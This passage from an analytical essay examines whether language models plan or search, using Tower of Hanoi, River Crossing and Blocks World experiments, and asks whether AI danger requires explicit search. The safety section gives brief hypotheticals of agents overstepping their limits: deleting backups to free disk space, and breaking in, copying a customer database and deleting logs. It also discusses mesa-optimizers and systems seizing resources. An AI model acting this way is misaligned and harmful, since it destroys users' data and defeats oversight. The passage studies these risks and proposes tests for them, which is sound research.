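which gives 2^n − 1. A simpler version alternates between two steps. Move the smallest disk one peg along in a fixed direction, wrapping around at the end, and then make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. Neither version requires comparing alternatives.

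*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) distinguishes planning (deciding what steps to take and in what order) from execution (carrying them out). It cites the Apple paper as a case in which researchers mistook failures of execution for limits on reasoning or planning.

One of the Apple experiments supports this reading. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution procedure in the prompt, the models failed at about the same puzzle size as before. If finding the method had been the main difficulty, supplying it should have helped. They repeated the test with Checker Jumping, whose solution is probably less familiar, and got a similar result. They describe this as a limitation in following logical steps, which is a different weakness from being unable to find a plan.

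We would also expect a sudden collapse from small, steady errors. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so if the error rate per move is constant, adding a disk roughly squares the chance of success. A model that solves the puzzle 90 percent of the time would succeed 81 percent of the time with one more disk, then 66, 43, 19 and 3 percent as further disks are added.

The real error rate doesn't seem to have been constant, though. If a model usually makes its first mistake around move 40, it gets about one move in 50 wrong. At that rate it would solve a five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, only about half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. It also made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with 10. So its moves became less reliable as the puzzle grew, even though the procedure stayed the same.

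Other researchers have since studied execution separately. *LEAD* (2026) puts the solution strategy for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping in the prompt, and finds that a model needs to divide a long task into parts to carry it out reliably. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that does this on a much larger scale, and reports that it solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. This shows that a system built from language models can execute a very long procedure, but this result, like the earlier failures, is not good evidence about whether the models search.

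The same applies to a test in Lawsen's reply. Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. Programming textbooks often use this puzzle to teach recursion, so a model could write the program from memory.

### What River Crossing showed

River Crossing requires comparing more alternatives, but the original experiment included puzzles with no solution. Lawsen pointed out that six or more pairs can't cross in the three-person boat it used. Models had scored zero on these puzzles for failing to solve them. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases from their revised results. They argue that their conclusion still stands because most models already failed with three pairs.

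When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable river-crossing problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one with 100 actor-agent pairs and a boat for four. This problem is easier than its size suggests because the solution repeats a simple template: two pairs cross, then one pair brings the boat back, until everyone is across after 197 crossings. Every actor stays with their own agent, so nobody breaks the rule. The result shows that the model can execute a template well, but gives little evidence about its ability to search.

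The model did worst on puzzles with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat. It can't repeat the same simple pattern there because two pairs don't fit in the boat. A search program would solve these puzzles easily, since five pairs and a boat allow at most 2,048 arrangements across the two banks. These small puzzles are therefore a much better test of search than a large Tower of Hanoi.

Shojaee and colleagues base their reply on the River Crossing puzzle with three pairs and a boat for two. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with it, so the failure of the models they tested does not generalize to all reasoning models. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few examples. If so, the fact that those models made about 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi but only four in River Crossing is evidence that they relied on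 familiar solutions.

Blocks World is the least clear of the four. The prompt required the fewest moves, which makes the problem NP-hard, but the checker accepted any valid plan. A model that followed the instructions might therefore have been solving a harder problem than the one being scored. DeepSeek-R1 also collapsed at 4 blocks when it always chose its most probable token, compared with 30 when it sampled normally. This difference makes it hard to treat the point of collapse as a fixed limit on the model's ability.

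### Does danger require explicit search?

Some writers on AI safety think the difference between direct and amortized optimization affects how dangerous a system can be.

1. A direct optimizer works out its answer from an objective when a problem arises. With enough computing power, it can act in ways completely unlike its past behaviour.
2. What an amortized system does in a new situation depends on how its learned function generalizes, and neural networks don't generalize reliably far beyond their training data.
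3. An amortized system will therefore tend to stay close to its past behaviour, and it is less likely to make a sudden leap in ability from a little new data.
4. Amortized systems are therefore safer.

On this view, the safety of a direct optimizer depends entirely on its objective, whereas developers can also influence an amortized system by choosing its training data. More computing power would make the system match that data more closely, which should make it safer if the data contain little dangerous behaviour. Supporters of this view accept that an amortized system may generalize badly and expect advanced systems to combine both kinds of optimization.

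The argument gives a good reason to expect more surprising plans from a system that searches. It gives a weaker reason to think an amortized system is safer, because a system that generalizes badly can also do something new and harmful. Suppose a company tells an agent to free up disk space. An agent that searches might consider deleting the backups, find that this frees the most space, and do it for the first time. An amortized agent that has learned to empty folders named "temp" might delete the backups on a computer where someone keeps them in such a folder. Developers need a better objective to prevent the first accident, and training examples with misleading folder names to prevent the second.

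The mesa-optimizers that Hubinger and colleagues warn about would be amortized in how they were trained, but they would search internally for ways to achieve an objective of their own, so the limits on amortized systems might not apply to them. One reply is that a forward pass has a fixed number of layers and can't loop, which leaves little room for a powerful search. But Sokoban networks have loops, and a language model can loop through its chain of thought.

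Tools make the distinction even less useful for judging a whole system. A language model that can't search can write a search program and run it, much as Lawsen's models wrote a program for Tower of Hanoi. It can also work with a verifier, as in Kambhampati's framework. The combined system can find plans unlike anything in the model's training data, even if every forward pass is purely amortized.

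A system can also do serious harm without search. A policy trained on records of successful computer break-ins could learn to try common passwords, copy a customer database and delete the logs. If this template works, the customers are harmed as much as if the system had chosen it by comparing alternatives.

Kambhampati joked in 2024 that if GPT-4 ever went rogue, people could stop it by giving it a simple planning problem. The joke assumes that a system has to plan well to be dangerous. But in the same year, he and his colleagues called the rush to build agents from language models concerning, because acting without being able to plan can have unpleasant consequences.

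How much planning a risk argument must assume depends on the kind of harm. Accidents and misuse require only that a system can act. The worry that AI systems will seize resources also requires that a system's choices consistently serve a lasting goal. Search can produce such choices, but training could also produce them as a habit. If gaining access to more computers raised a model's reward on many training tasks, the model might learn to seek access whenever it could. It might then keep doing so after access stopped being useful, as an overtrained rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants.

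The worry that AI systems could find strategies nobody has seen before depends most on search, or on a learned function that generalizes as well as search does. Garriga-Alonso considers planning by AI systems the most likely source of existential risk without human intervention, but he says it accounts for less than half of existential risk overall.

### Four claims in a testable form

In *Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues point out that a task with many steps isn't automatically a planning problem. They recommend that researchers define the states, actions and goals, check solutions with an independent program, compare systems that offer the same guarantees, and report all the time, memory and retries each system used. Claims in the wider dispute would also be easier to settle if they were this specific.

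A skeptic could narrow "language models can't plan" to a claim about one model, one set of problems and one resource limit, for example by predicting that a certain model, with one attempt and no tools, will solve fewer than half of 100 new Blocksworld problems with random names and room for only three stacks. A classical planner would first confirm that the problems are solvable. If the skeptic's real objection is that the model offers no guarantee, a high score wouldn't refute it.

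Someone who thinks language models only retrieve could predict that, among equally difficult problems, models do better on those that more closely resemble their training data. Researchers could test this on a model whose training data they can examine, using pairs of problems that require the same amount of search but where a familiar method solves only one. Similar scores on both would count against retrieval of familiar methods, and a large gap would support it.

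Proponents who claim that a model searches because it plans should specify which evaluation affects which choice. In a Countdown puzzle, researchers could edit the model's text so that a failed attempt appears to reach the target, and see whether the model stops there. They could also lower the model's internal estimate of how good one option's outcome will be, without changing how familiar the option is. If such changes did not affect the model's choices across many problems, proponents would have to give up the claim that it was searching in the way they described.

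To test the claim that "a model that doesn't search is safe", researchers need to compare systems of similar ability, with and without signs of search, each with the tools and chains of thought it would have in use. They could give the systems tasks that include a harmful shortcut, some similar to the training tasks and some very different. If the systems without signs of search took the shortcut as often as the others, the claim would be false. If they took it less often in unfamiliar tasks while completing just as many, the result would support the argument that amortized systems are safer.
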